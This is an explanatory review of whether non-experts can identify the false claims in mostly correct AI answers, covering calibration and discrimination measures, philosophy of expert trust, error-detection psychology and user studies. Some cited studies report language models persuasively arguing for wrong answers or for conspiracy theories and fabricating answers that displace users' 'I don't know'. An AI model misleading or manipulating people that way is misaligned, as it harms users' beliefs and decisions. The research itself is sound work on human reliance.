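# Can non-experts tell which parts of a partly correct AI answer to trust

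## What it means to trust the right parts of an answer

Chatbots and AI search tools run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write replies to questions. The replies are fluent whether or not they are accurate, and a single reply can contain both true and false statements. People often ask these systems about subjects they do not know well, such as a diagnosis, a tenancy contract or a period of history. They must then decide which parts of the reply to believe and which to look up.

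Suppose someone asks for a short account of the First Punic War and gets this:

> Rome and Carthage fought the First Punic War from 264 to 243 BCE. The war began over the Sicilian city of Messana, and much of the fighting took place at sea. Rome won. Carthage gave up Sicily and paid a large indemnity.

The war ended in 241 BCE, not 243, but everything else in the reply is correct. The mistake is realistic. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses "264 to 243 BCE" as an example of a wrong answer from a model. A historian of Rome would notice the wrong date, but nothing in the reply would alert other readers to it. The false year is in the same sentence as a true one, in the same tone, and 21 years is a plausible length for a war. Even a reader willing to look something up has no reason to check the end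 date rather than Messana or the indemnity.

### Basic terms

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that someone can check by itself and find true or false. The reply above contains about eight, depending on how finely we divide it. For example, "from 264 to 243 BCE" can count as one false claim, or as a true claim about when the war started and a false one about when it ended. Any figure for the share of true claims in an answer depends on choices like this.

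A *partly correct answer* contains both true and false claims. A *non-expert* is a reader who lacks the subject knowledge to judge a claim directly, so even a cardiologist is a non-expert on the Punic Wars.

*Overreliance* means accepting what the AI says when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting what it says when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling about a system. They also use the word for giving an AI a task it should not have, but that wider sense is not needed here. A student who copies the wrong date, 243 BCE, into an essay overrelies, while one who discards the whole reply because chatbots make things up underrelies on its seven true claims. The same person can do both, accepting the date because it looks ordinary and doubting Messana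 because the name is unfamiliar.

*Verification* is checking a claim against something other than the answer itself, such as an encyclopedia or a person who knows the subject. Rereading the answer and noting how sure it sounds is not verification. Checking takes time, so a reader who verifies every claim loses much of the benefit of asking. Knowing which claims to check first therefore helps a great deal.

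### Calibration and discrimination

To find out whether readers trust the right claims, researchers usually ask them how likely each claim is to be true, from 0% to 100%. Good ratings have two separate qualities. *Calibration* means that the reader's confidence matches the share of claims that are true, so about 80% of the claims rated at 80% are true. *Discrimination* means that the reader gives true claims higher ratings than false ones.

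A reader can judge an answer's overall accuracy correctly without being able to tell its true claims from its false ones, or the reverse. For example, an answer might make ten claims, eight of them true. Reader A knows that the system is right about 80% of the time and gives every claim an 80% chance of being true. Reader B gives each of the eight true claims a 70% chance and each of the two false ones a 40% chance.

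| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the eight true claims | 80% | 70% |
| Confidence in the two false claims | 80% | 40% |
| Average confidence (80% of claims are true) | 80% | 64% |
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Area under the curve (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.104 |

Reader A is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which two of the answer's claims are false. Reader B has identified both, despite being too cautious on average.

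The *calibration error* in the table is the measure that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, apply to people's judgements of AI answers. It sorts claims into groups by stated confidence, takes the distance in each group between average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages those distances, weighting each group by its size:

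calibration error = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence in group − share true in group|

Reader A has one group, in which confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the error is 0. Reader B's error is 0.8 × |0.70 − 1| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0| = 0.32.

The *area under the curve* measures discrimination. It is the probability that a true claim picked at random has received more confidence than a false claim picked at random, with ties counting as half:

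area = (pairs in which the true claim has more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (true claims × false claims)

Ten claims of which eight are true give 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Reader A ties on all 16 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Reader B puts the true claim higher in all 16 and scores 1. (The curve in the name plots the share of true claims a reader would accept against the share of false ones, as the cutoff for acceptance moves from strict to lax.)

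The *Brier score* combines the two qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form it is the average squared distance between confidence and truth:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, fᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and dᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Reader A scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16, and Reader B scores (8 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.104. Brier's original score ranged from 0 to 2, so scores in older papers can be twice as large for the same performance.

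Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed, and the formula has that property. Someone who thinks a claim has probability p of being true, but states q, can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews several ways of taking the score apart. The most widely used, due to Murphy, splits it into three terms:

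Brier score = s(1 − s) + miscalibration − discrimination

The first term depends only on s, the share of claims that are true, which the reader cannot control. With eight true claims in ten, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For Reader A, the other two terms are both 0. Reader B adds 0.104 for miscalibration and subtracts 0.16 for discrimination, which cancels the first term. Reader B's remaining error is therefore all miscalibration, and the score would drop to 0 if Reader B learned to treat "70%" as "true" and "40%" as "false". Reader A can only move all ten numbers up or down together, and 80% already gives the best score.

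Yates notes that meteorologists called forecasters who always state the overall frequency "no skill" forecasters, and thinks the term fits anyone who gives the same forecast every time. Yates also complained that research emphasised calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities. The complaint applies well to partly correct answers, because a reader can become calibrated just by learning the system's average accuracy, which does not help to find a single false claim. If Reader A has time to verify two of the ten claims, the chance of picking the two false ones is 1 in 45, while Reader B checks those two first.

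Calibration still matters when a decision depends on the probability a reader assigns to a claim. If the ten claims concern a medicine and both readers act only on claims they put at 75% or higher, Reader B acts on none of them and misses eight pieces of good advice, while Reader A acts on all ten, including the two false ones.

Brier scores from different sets of claims are also hard to compare, because they depend partly on the share of claims that are true. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 on patients of whom 10% had the disease and the other 0.23 on patients of whom 45% had it. Lower scores are better, but the first diagnostician did 0.04 worse than a constant forecast at the true rate would have done, while the second did 0.0175 better. Similarly, a reader who cannot tell true claims from false ones will still get a low Brier score on an answer in which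 95% of the claims are true.

### How experiments measure trust

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, following research on how people work with machines. People often rely more on systems they trust more, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, regardless of how much they trust it. Experiments therefore use several measures, which do not all capture the same thing.

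The simplest measure of trust is a rating. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) has participants rate twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task, including "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system." Such ratings are easy to collect, but they concern the system as a whole. A participant who believes all the true claims and none of the false ones could give the same rating as one who believes only the false ones. Asking participants how likely a particular answer is to be right is more informative, because researchers can then compute calibration and discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues did this and found that lay people's confidence in AI answers was worse on both measures than the models' own internal confidence.

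Agreement with the AI measures behaviour. Participants answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. The first answer is important because someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have already known the answer. Agreement also has to be split by whether the AI was right, because a single overall rate mixes overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, with underreliance, which is rejecting a right one.

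Final accuracy, the share of questions people get right with the AI's help, is closer to what most users care about, but it depends heavily on the AI. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who copies every answer scores 90% without judging anything. Final accuracy is therefore useful when compared with the accuracy of the AI alone and of the person alone.

Finally, researchers can log what people do on the screen, such as opening a cited source or copying text from the answer. A click on a source shows that someone began to check a claim, but not that they read the page or noticed that it failed to support the claim. Records of ordinary chatbot use have a similar limit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* observes that these records show what users say next, but not most of their beliefs or later decisions.

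A design can raise rated trust without helping readers. If a more polished version of the same ten claims raises Reader A's rating of each from 80% to 95%, the area under the curve stays at 0.5 and the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18. More trust is an improvement when it goes to true claims, or when people had been underrating the system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites earlier experiments which found that citations can raise trust even when the cited source gives weak support.

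Trust ratings can also fall without a detectable change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks AI answers about research papers into claims and shows the evidence beside each one. The study's 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their measured reliance did not differ significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest change in reliance, but the result is a good reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of behaviour.

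### Wholly right or wrong answers, and mixed ones

Most experiments on trust in AI use answers that are either entirely right or entirely wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct option every time, half of the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn the difference, and the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was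 always right.

The group in the middle had a "mixed" advisor, which varied only between conversations. In each conversation, the model argued for one option, which the participant could accept or reject. The Punic War reply contains eight claims that a reader can judge separately, and the best response is to accept seven of them.

Readers need a different kind of help with a partly correct answer. General wariness protects them from an advisor who is always wrong, but here it leads them to reject true claims along with the false one. Feedback on a one-part answer tells them whether the whole answer was right, but learning that Carthage did give up Sicily doesn't tell them whether the dates are right, and may even make them more comfortable with those dates. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of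 them. Readers of an answer with seven true claims and one false one have less reason to be on their guard.

Some of the differences could favour the reader of a mixed answer. For example, claims in the same answer can contradict each other. If the Punic War reply had also said that the war lasted 23 years, a reader who knew no Roman history could have caught the wrong date by subtraction. So mixed answers may not always be harder to judge, and an aid that works on whole answers may not work on them. Ibrahim and colleagues list partly correct output among the features of language models that complicate traditional measures of overreliance. Experiments with whole answers are still useful as indirect evidence because they can show whether a cue changes what people believe at all. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to help them sort true claims from false ones.

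### How often current models are wrong

The best current models are right most of the time, but they make errors in unexpected places. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least some of the time and solving it reliably ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

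The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it, and they graded whole answers rather than the claims inside them, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. The important result for a non-expert is the unevenness. A correct reply to one question is weaker evidence than it seems that the model will get a nearly identical one right. The difficulty of a question is also a poor guide to where the errors will be. These models can solve advanced mathematics problems and still miscount mugs, which most people would not expect.

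Ul Islam and colleagues asked 16 small open models, all much weaker than today's best, 3,000 factual questions, first one at a time and then in groups of five that called for one longer answer. Almost all of the models did better on the separate questions. In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Errors also clustered, with the next fact right only 24% of the time after three wrong facts in a row, but 57% of the time after four right ones. Part of this clustering may reflect how well a model knew each topic, since half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. Either way, a reader who catches one false claim in such an answer has good reason to check the next one.

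## Why theory predicts that non-experts will struggle

Philosophers and psychologists studied how people decide whom and what to believe long before chatbots existed. Much of their work is about choosing between sources, so it is less useful to a reader who has already chosen a source and wants to find the one false claim in a mostly true answer.

### The novice and the experts

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a modern version of the question and asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The layperson, or novice, has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust is necessarily blind. Goldman is less pessimistic and lists five kinds of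 evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Someone reading an AI answer instead has one source and must decide which of its statements to believe. A reader who used Goldman's evidence perfectly to pick the most reliable chatbot available could still copy the wrong date for the end of the First Punic War.

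Arguments help a novice least, because most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can therefore rarely judge the argument itself. In a debate, a novice can at least notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, which is some evidence of greater knowledge. An ordinary AI answer has no opponent to raise objections. The reader can ask the model to defend 243 BCE, but the experiment by Jones and colleagues showed that models can argue well for wrong answers. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies as a sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

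Agreement is more promising, because it can concern a single claim. The reader can ask a second chatbot when the war ended. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second source asserting it:

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The left side measures how strongly the two assertions together support the claim. Suppose the first chatbot's assertion alone contributes a factor of 3. If the second agrees with it 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the last factor is 1 and the total stays at 3. If the second agrees 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% when it is false, the last factor is 4 and the total rises to 12. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing however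 many there are. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share some errors, and a novice has no easy way to find out how independent they are. Disagreement is more useful, because if the second chatbot gives 241 BCE, the reader knows that at least one of them is wrong and which date to look up.

Appraisals of AI systems are mostly benchmark scores, which are averages over many questions, so a reader can't use them to judge a particular sentence. Knowing a source's interests can sometimes help a reader decide which claims to doubt. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. By the same reasoning, a reader might doubt what a chatbot writes about its own maker's products. But many AI errors, such as giving a date for the end of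 a Roman war that is two years off, serve no one's interests.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can score some answers in an unfamiliar field because some esoteric statements later become exoteric, meaning that non-experts can check them. In 2000, most people could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there will know on the day. Anyone can also see whether a repaired air conditioner works, or whether a spreadsheet formula from a chatbot gives the right total. No such event lets a reader check a historical date. Even a complete track record gives the reader only an average, which leaves them in the position of Reader A in the previous section.

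### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. People use some of these to assess whether a source is competent on the topic and honest, and others to assess how well the content fits what they already believe.

The second check takes little effort because it is a by-product of understanding. To make sense of a statement, people call to mind a few related beliefs, and they think harder if the statement conflicts with one. Sperber and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears that Gil is only 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so either the new information or the old belief is probably wrong, but the listener notices this only because they know something about medical training. A reader with no beliefs about when the First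 Punic War ended has none that could conflict with a date of 243 BCE. Patchy knowledge can also lead readers to doubt true claims. Someone who associates the Punic Wars with Hannibal crossing the Alps, which happened in the second war, may doubt that much of the first took place at sea.

The check on the source can also fail, because judging competence topic by topic takes effort and people often rely on a general impression instead. Fluent speech is at least weak evidence that a person is competent, since people tend to hesitate or become vague when they don't know a subject. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so readers can't use its fluency to tell which subjects it is competent in. Looking for dishonest motives won't expose the wrong date either, because the date is an ordinary mistake.

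Psychologists also use "fluency" to mean the ease with which a person takes in a statement, and this feeling of ease affects belief. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. *The face of illusory truth* cites evidence that people use ease as a guide to truth when they are quite unsure of the facts, as non-experts are with most of an AI answer. Wording also affects belief. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, people are more likely to believe that 61% of German women are unsatisfied with their appearance than that 39% are satisfied, although the two claims are equivalent.

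People are not necessarily gullible by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people accept whatever they are told and only afterwards consider rejecting it. Their participants read sentences supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that these participants had no reason to assess the sentences, because nothing of interest to them depended on what a Monishna was. Other researchers ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people watch where others are going without thinking about it and pay closer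 attention when someone behaves oddly.

In two experiments with 122 children aged four to seven, those who had heard more false statements gathered more evidence before deciding about a claim on a new topic (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*). But the children could detect these errors. A flawed AI answer looks the same as a perfect one to a non-expert who cannot detect its errors, so it gives them no reason to become more careful.

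### Errors that are rare

Readers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for them. The evidence comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts that when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare in such a task, observers became much more likely to miss them. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. It is also hard to reduce. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

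The usual explanation, as Cox (2026) describes it in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, observers want stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner. As a result, they also raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems. Pooling their judgements usually reduced misses, except in a condition where only 10% of the items were targets. Individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, so adding more judgements did not lower the group's miss rate.

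Applying this effect to the sentences of an AI answer is an inference. The nearest direct test, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, used news headlines. Participants judged headlines in feeds that were mostly true or mostly false. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was less common. The researchers argue that this can be a reasonable adaptation, because people who expect mostly true content will usually be right to accept it. Each headline stood alone, whereas claims in an AI answer share a source and a context.

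Finding errors by reading should be harder than visual search, because an airport screener knows what a gun looks like, while a non-expert can look straight at "243 BCE" without recognising it as an error. On the other hand, a rate of one false claim in eight is far higher than the rate of cancer in mammograms, which is about 0.5%. Fewer errors can also get through in total even when readers miss a larger share of them. If the share of false claims fell from 20% to 2% while the share of errors that readers missed doubled from 30% to 60%, the errors missed per hundred claims would fall from 6 to 1.2.

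Evidence is mixed on whether a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", would help. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes a visual search experiment in which researchers told participants that targets would be either frequent or rare, regardless of how frequent they really were. Errors followed the real frequency and not the instructions, though participants may not have believed the instructions. Warnings have had more effect with written statements. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* cites a study in which telling people that many of the statements they had seen were false substantially reduced the illusory truth effect. Even when a general warning works, readers still have to work out which claims are false.

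### When checking is worth the cost

A reader who cannot judge a claim directly can look it up. This pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss that the reader would then avoid, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a reader of the earlier reply about the First Punic War knows that one claim in eight tends to be false in such answers, but not which one. Checking a claim takes 3 minutes and exposes a false one 90% of the time. A student making revision notes would need 20 minutes to correct a wrong fact later, while someone writing a museum panel would need 600 minutes to replace the panel.

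| | Revision notes | Museum panel |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one false claim | 20 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Average saving from one check | 2.25 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| Cost of one check | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Chance of error above which a check pays | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| Best policy | Check nothing | Check all eight claims |

Neither reader has a reason to check only some of the claims. With no clue about where the error is, p is the same for all eight, so if one check is worth making, they all are. (This assumes that the claims are equally important and equally easy to check. If one of them matters much more than the others, the reader can start there.)

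A clue about where the errors lie changes this for the student. Suppose the student learns that errors in such answers are usually in the dates, and puts the chance of error at 45% for each of the two dates and just under 2% for each of the other six claims. Checking both dates takes 6 minutes and saves about 16 minutes on average, while the other claims are not worth checking. The student is about 10 minutes better off, even though the answer is no more accurate. The museum writer should still check everything, because at those stakes even a 2% chance of error justifies 3 minutes of checking. So a clue is most useful when mistakes are neither trivial nor very serious.

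Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a fuller model in which people also choose how long to spend looking for an error in an AI draft. Checking pays when the share of faulty drafts is above

κ ÷ (C − R)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, C is the cost of letting it through, and R is the cost of repairing it. With values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, someone who knows the true error rate will respond to a better model by checking less, and will let through as many errors as before. In this range, a better model saves time without making the finished work more accurate.

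In this model, trusting too much is also worse than trusting too little. If the error rate is well above the threshold, a user who believes it is ten times lower than it really is loses 33.5 minutes per task on average, counting the later damage. A user who believes it is ten times higher loses about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, which could check up to nine figures in briefs that another AI had drafted. Its instructions said that a full check would take 27 minutes and a missed error would waste 600, so checking everything saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When told that 2% of drafts had an error, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four cases. At 10% and above, it always checked everything. This was not quite the best policy, because the reviewer had some ability to guess where the error was. When allowed a single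 check, it chose the incorrect figure about twice as often as chance would. Misleading the reviewer about the error rate did much more harm. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the reviewer believed it was 3%, an incorrect figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

How an AI responds to written costs is weak evidence of how people behave, but some evidence from human studies suggests that people's effort depends on how reliable the AI seems. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Non-experts may therefore check too little and still reject good advice.

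Theory alone cannot show how large the failure is or which aids help. The size of the failure depends on how well people can sense which claims are risky, and lay readers may have partial clues, such as a suspicion of exact figures. A confidence mark could change a reader's estimate of p for a particular claim, and a link to the right passage could lower c, but only if people notice these aids, understand them and act on them.

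## How well readers spot errors without help

How many errors readers catch depends heavily on what they already know. In one experiment, they rejected nearly nine in ten false sentences about a picture they had just seen. In another, they read answers to general questions and correctly judged fewer than three in ten of the answers that contained a small error. Both experiments placed false details among true ones. Two other studies used answers that were right or wrong as a whole, but they recorded behaviour that ratings don't capture, such as whether people still admit they don't know and whether they look anything up.

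### Small errors in otherwise correct answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 answers on a five-point scale. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Some were genuine, some contained a major error, and others were genuine answers to which the researchers had added a minor error. The minor errors most resemble the wrong date in the Punic War reply.

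| Type of answer | Mean accuracy rating (out of 5) | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% |
| Minor error | 3.21 | 29% |
| Major error | 2.43 | 53% |

Someone who rated at random would have been correct 40% of the time, since two of the five ratings counted as correct for each answer. Participants were correct less often than that on answers with a minor error.

The 29% probably understates how well readers did. An answer with one small mistake is still mostly true, so someone who noticed the mistake could reasonably have chosen the middle rating, which counted as wrong. On average, readers rated answers with a minor error 0.78 points below genuine ones and 0.78 points above those with a major error, so as a group they did respond to the difference.

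Two patterns could produce that average. Most readers may have felt a faint doubt about the flawed answers, or about a quarter may have recognised the error and given the lowest rating while the rest rated the answer as if it were genuine (0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 3.99 ≈ 3.21). A faint doubt could help most readers decide what to check, but under the second pattern about three-quarters of readers would have no doubt to guide them.

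Participants rated each answer as a whole and did not mark the part they thought was wrong. Someone who rated a flawed answer low because they doubted one of its true claims would still have counted as correct. The results therefore don't show what share of false claims readers pick out or what share of true claims they wrongly reject.

Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. They were better at recognising false answers and did not rate genuine answers significantly lower. Perhaps the warning led them to read more carefully and use what they already knew. But two of the three kinds of answer in this experiment contained errors, so the warning was more appropriate here than it would be for a current chatbot that is right most of the time.

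Readers may also become less careful over a long session. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge replies from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and judged some well-written but wrong answers to be credible.

### Errors that readers have the knowledge to catch

Readers do much better when they have the relevant facts fresh in mind. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 people, mostly students, looked at a picture for six seconds, then judged whether a sentence shown one word at a time matched it. The researchers took the sentences from a small AI model's descriptions of 60 pictures. For each picture, they chose one accurate sentence and one with a clear error, such as an object that was not there or the wrong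 number of people.

Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught 91% of errors about how things in the picture were related, 89% of errors about which objects were present, and 86% of errors about attributes such as number or action. The differences between these three rates were not statistically significant. All three are above the overall 84%, so participants must have done worse on the true sentences. The figures imply that they rejected about 88% of the false sentences and about 20% of the true ones.

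When most sentences are true, a false-alarm rate of 20% can mean that most of the sentences a reader rejects are true. Suppose a reader with these rates judges an answer of eight sentences, one of which is false. The reader will usually reject the false sentence, along with 1.4 true ones on average, so about 39% of the rejected sentences will be false. In practice, both rates would probably change, because people tend to miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms when errors are rare.

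Zhu and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). When participants caught an error, the false word had produced a larger average response than ordinary words did. The difference began about a tenth of a second after the word appeared and was also present in later periods that other research links to fitting a word into its context and to reanalysing a sentence.

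When participants missed an error, their response to the false word did not differ significantly from their response to ordinary words at any stage. The researchers then trained programs to identify false words from the recordings alone. For errors that participants had caught, the best program reached an area under the curve of 0.94 when trained and tested on the same person. For missed errors, the best result was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

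Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, plausible errors can fail to trigger the mental processes people use to check facts. If so, readers who miss an error have no doubt to ignore. But the evidence is limited. Each participant missed only about seven of the 60 errors, which is very few for averaging a noisy signal, and the researchers estimate that the experiment could detect only medium-sized or larger effects. Around 0.4 seconds, responses to missed and caught errors did not differ significantly, so the researchers raise the possibility that people register some conflict without becoming aware of it.

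The conditions also favoured the participants. They knew they were looking for errors, half of the sentences were false, and the picture let them check every sentence. Non-experts usually have nothing like the picture to check an AI answer against, so most of the errors they face are likely to resemble the ones that participants missed.

### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

A reader who cannot tell whether a claim is true can still decline to rely on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects this choice. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

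The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, and its wrong answers were wrong as a whole. Participants in the AI groups could ask to see the model's answer in the first four experiments and were shown it automatically in the last.

Three of the experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. The table shows "I don't know" responses (including blanks) and correct answers as shares of all questions.

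| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

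Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. Among its participants with no money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for those working alone and 75.9 for those with the AI.

In Experiment 3, people with no AI and no money at stake got 28% of the questions right, declined 32% and got 40% wrong. With the AI, people got 87% wrong. Of the 47 additional wrong answers per hundred questions, 30 correspond to the drop in "I don't know" and 17 to the drop in right answers. So some people must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for one the AI had made up.

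In Experiment 3, people could leave any of the six questions blank without losing money, and answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. People without the AI came close to this standard. They got 46% of the answers they gave right and lost an average of half a cent per question. People with the AI got only 17% right and lost an average of 6 cents per question.

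Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Experiment 3, it reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and people with the AI gave more right answers and more "I don't know" responses. The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when AI advice was available, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that AI advice mainly makes people less willing to say "I don't know", since people can still say it when they have a reason to. But the payment was small and left most of the AI advice's effect in place. Larger losses might change behaviour more.

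Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and from ordinary experience with chatbots they could reasonably have expected one to know the colour of a film costume. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people who followed their advice would often have done well.

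The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people treat an answer whose reliability they cannot judge than of how often AI misleads them. The researchers note that nobody knows whether "I don't know" responses would fall as sharply if the advice were usually right. If they did, most of the additional answers would be correct. A reader of the Punic War reply who stopped saying "I don't know" would gain seven true beliefs and one false one, and might hold all eight with the same confidence.

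Hearing more of an AI's reasoning does not reliably help people spot a false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Arguments against the theory were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for it. They produced more of the large changes in belief, but people who heard arguments for the theory reported more trust in AI afterwards. Because the model was deliberately trying to persuade people, the study is only indirect evidence about how well they spot ordinary AI mistakes.

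### Who checks, and how much it helps

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne did in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For every participant, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Each question had a single answer, so this experiment also tested how people judged whole answers, not parts of them.

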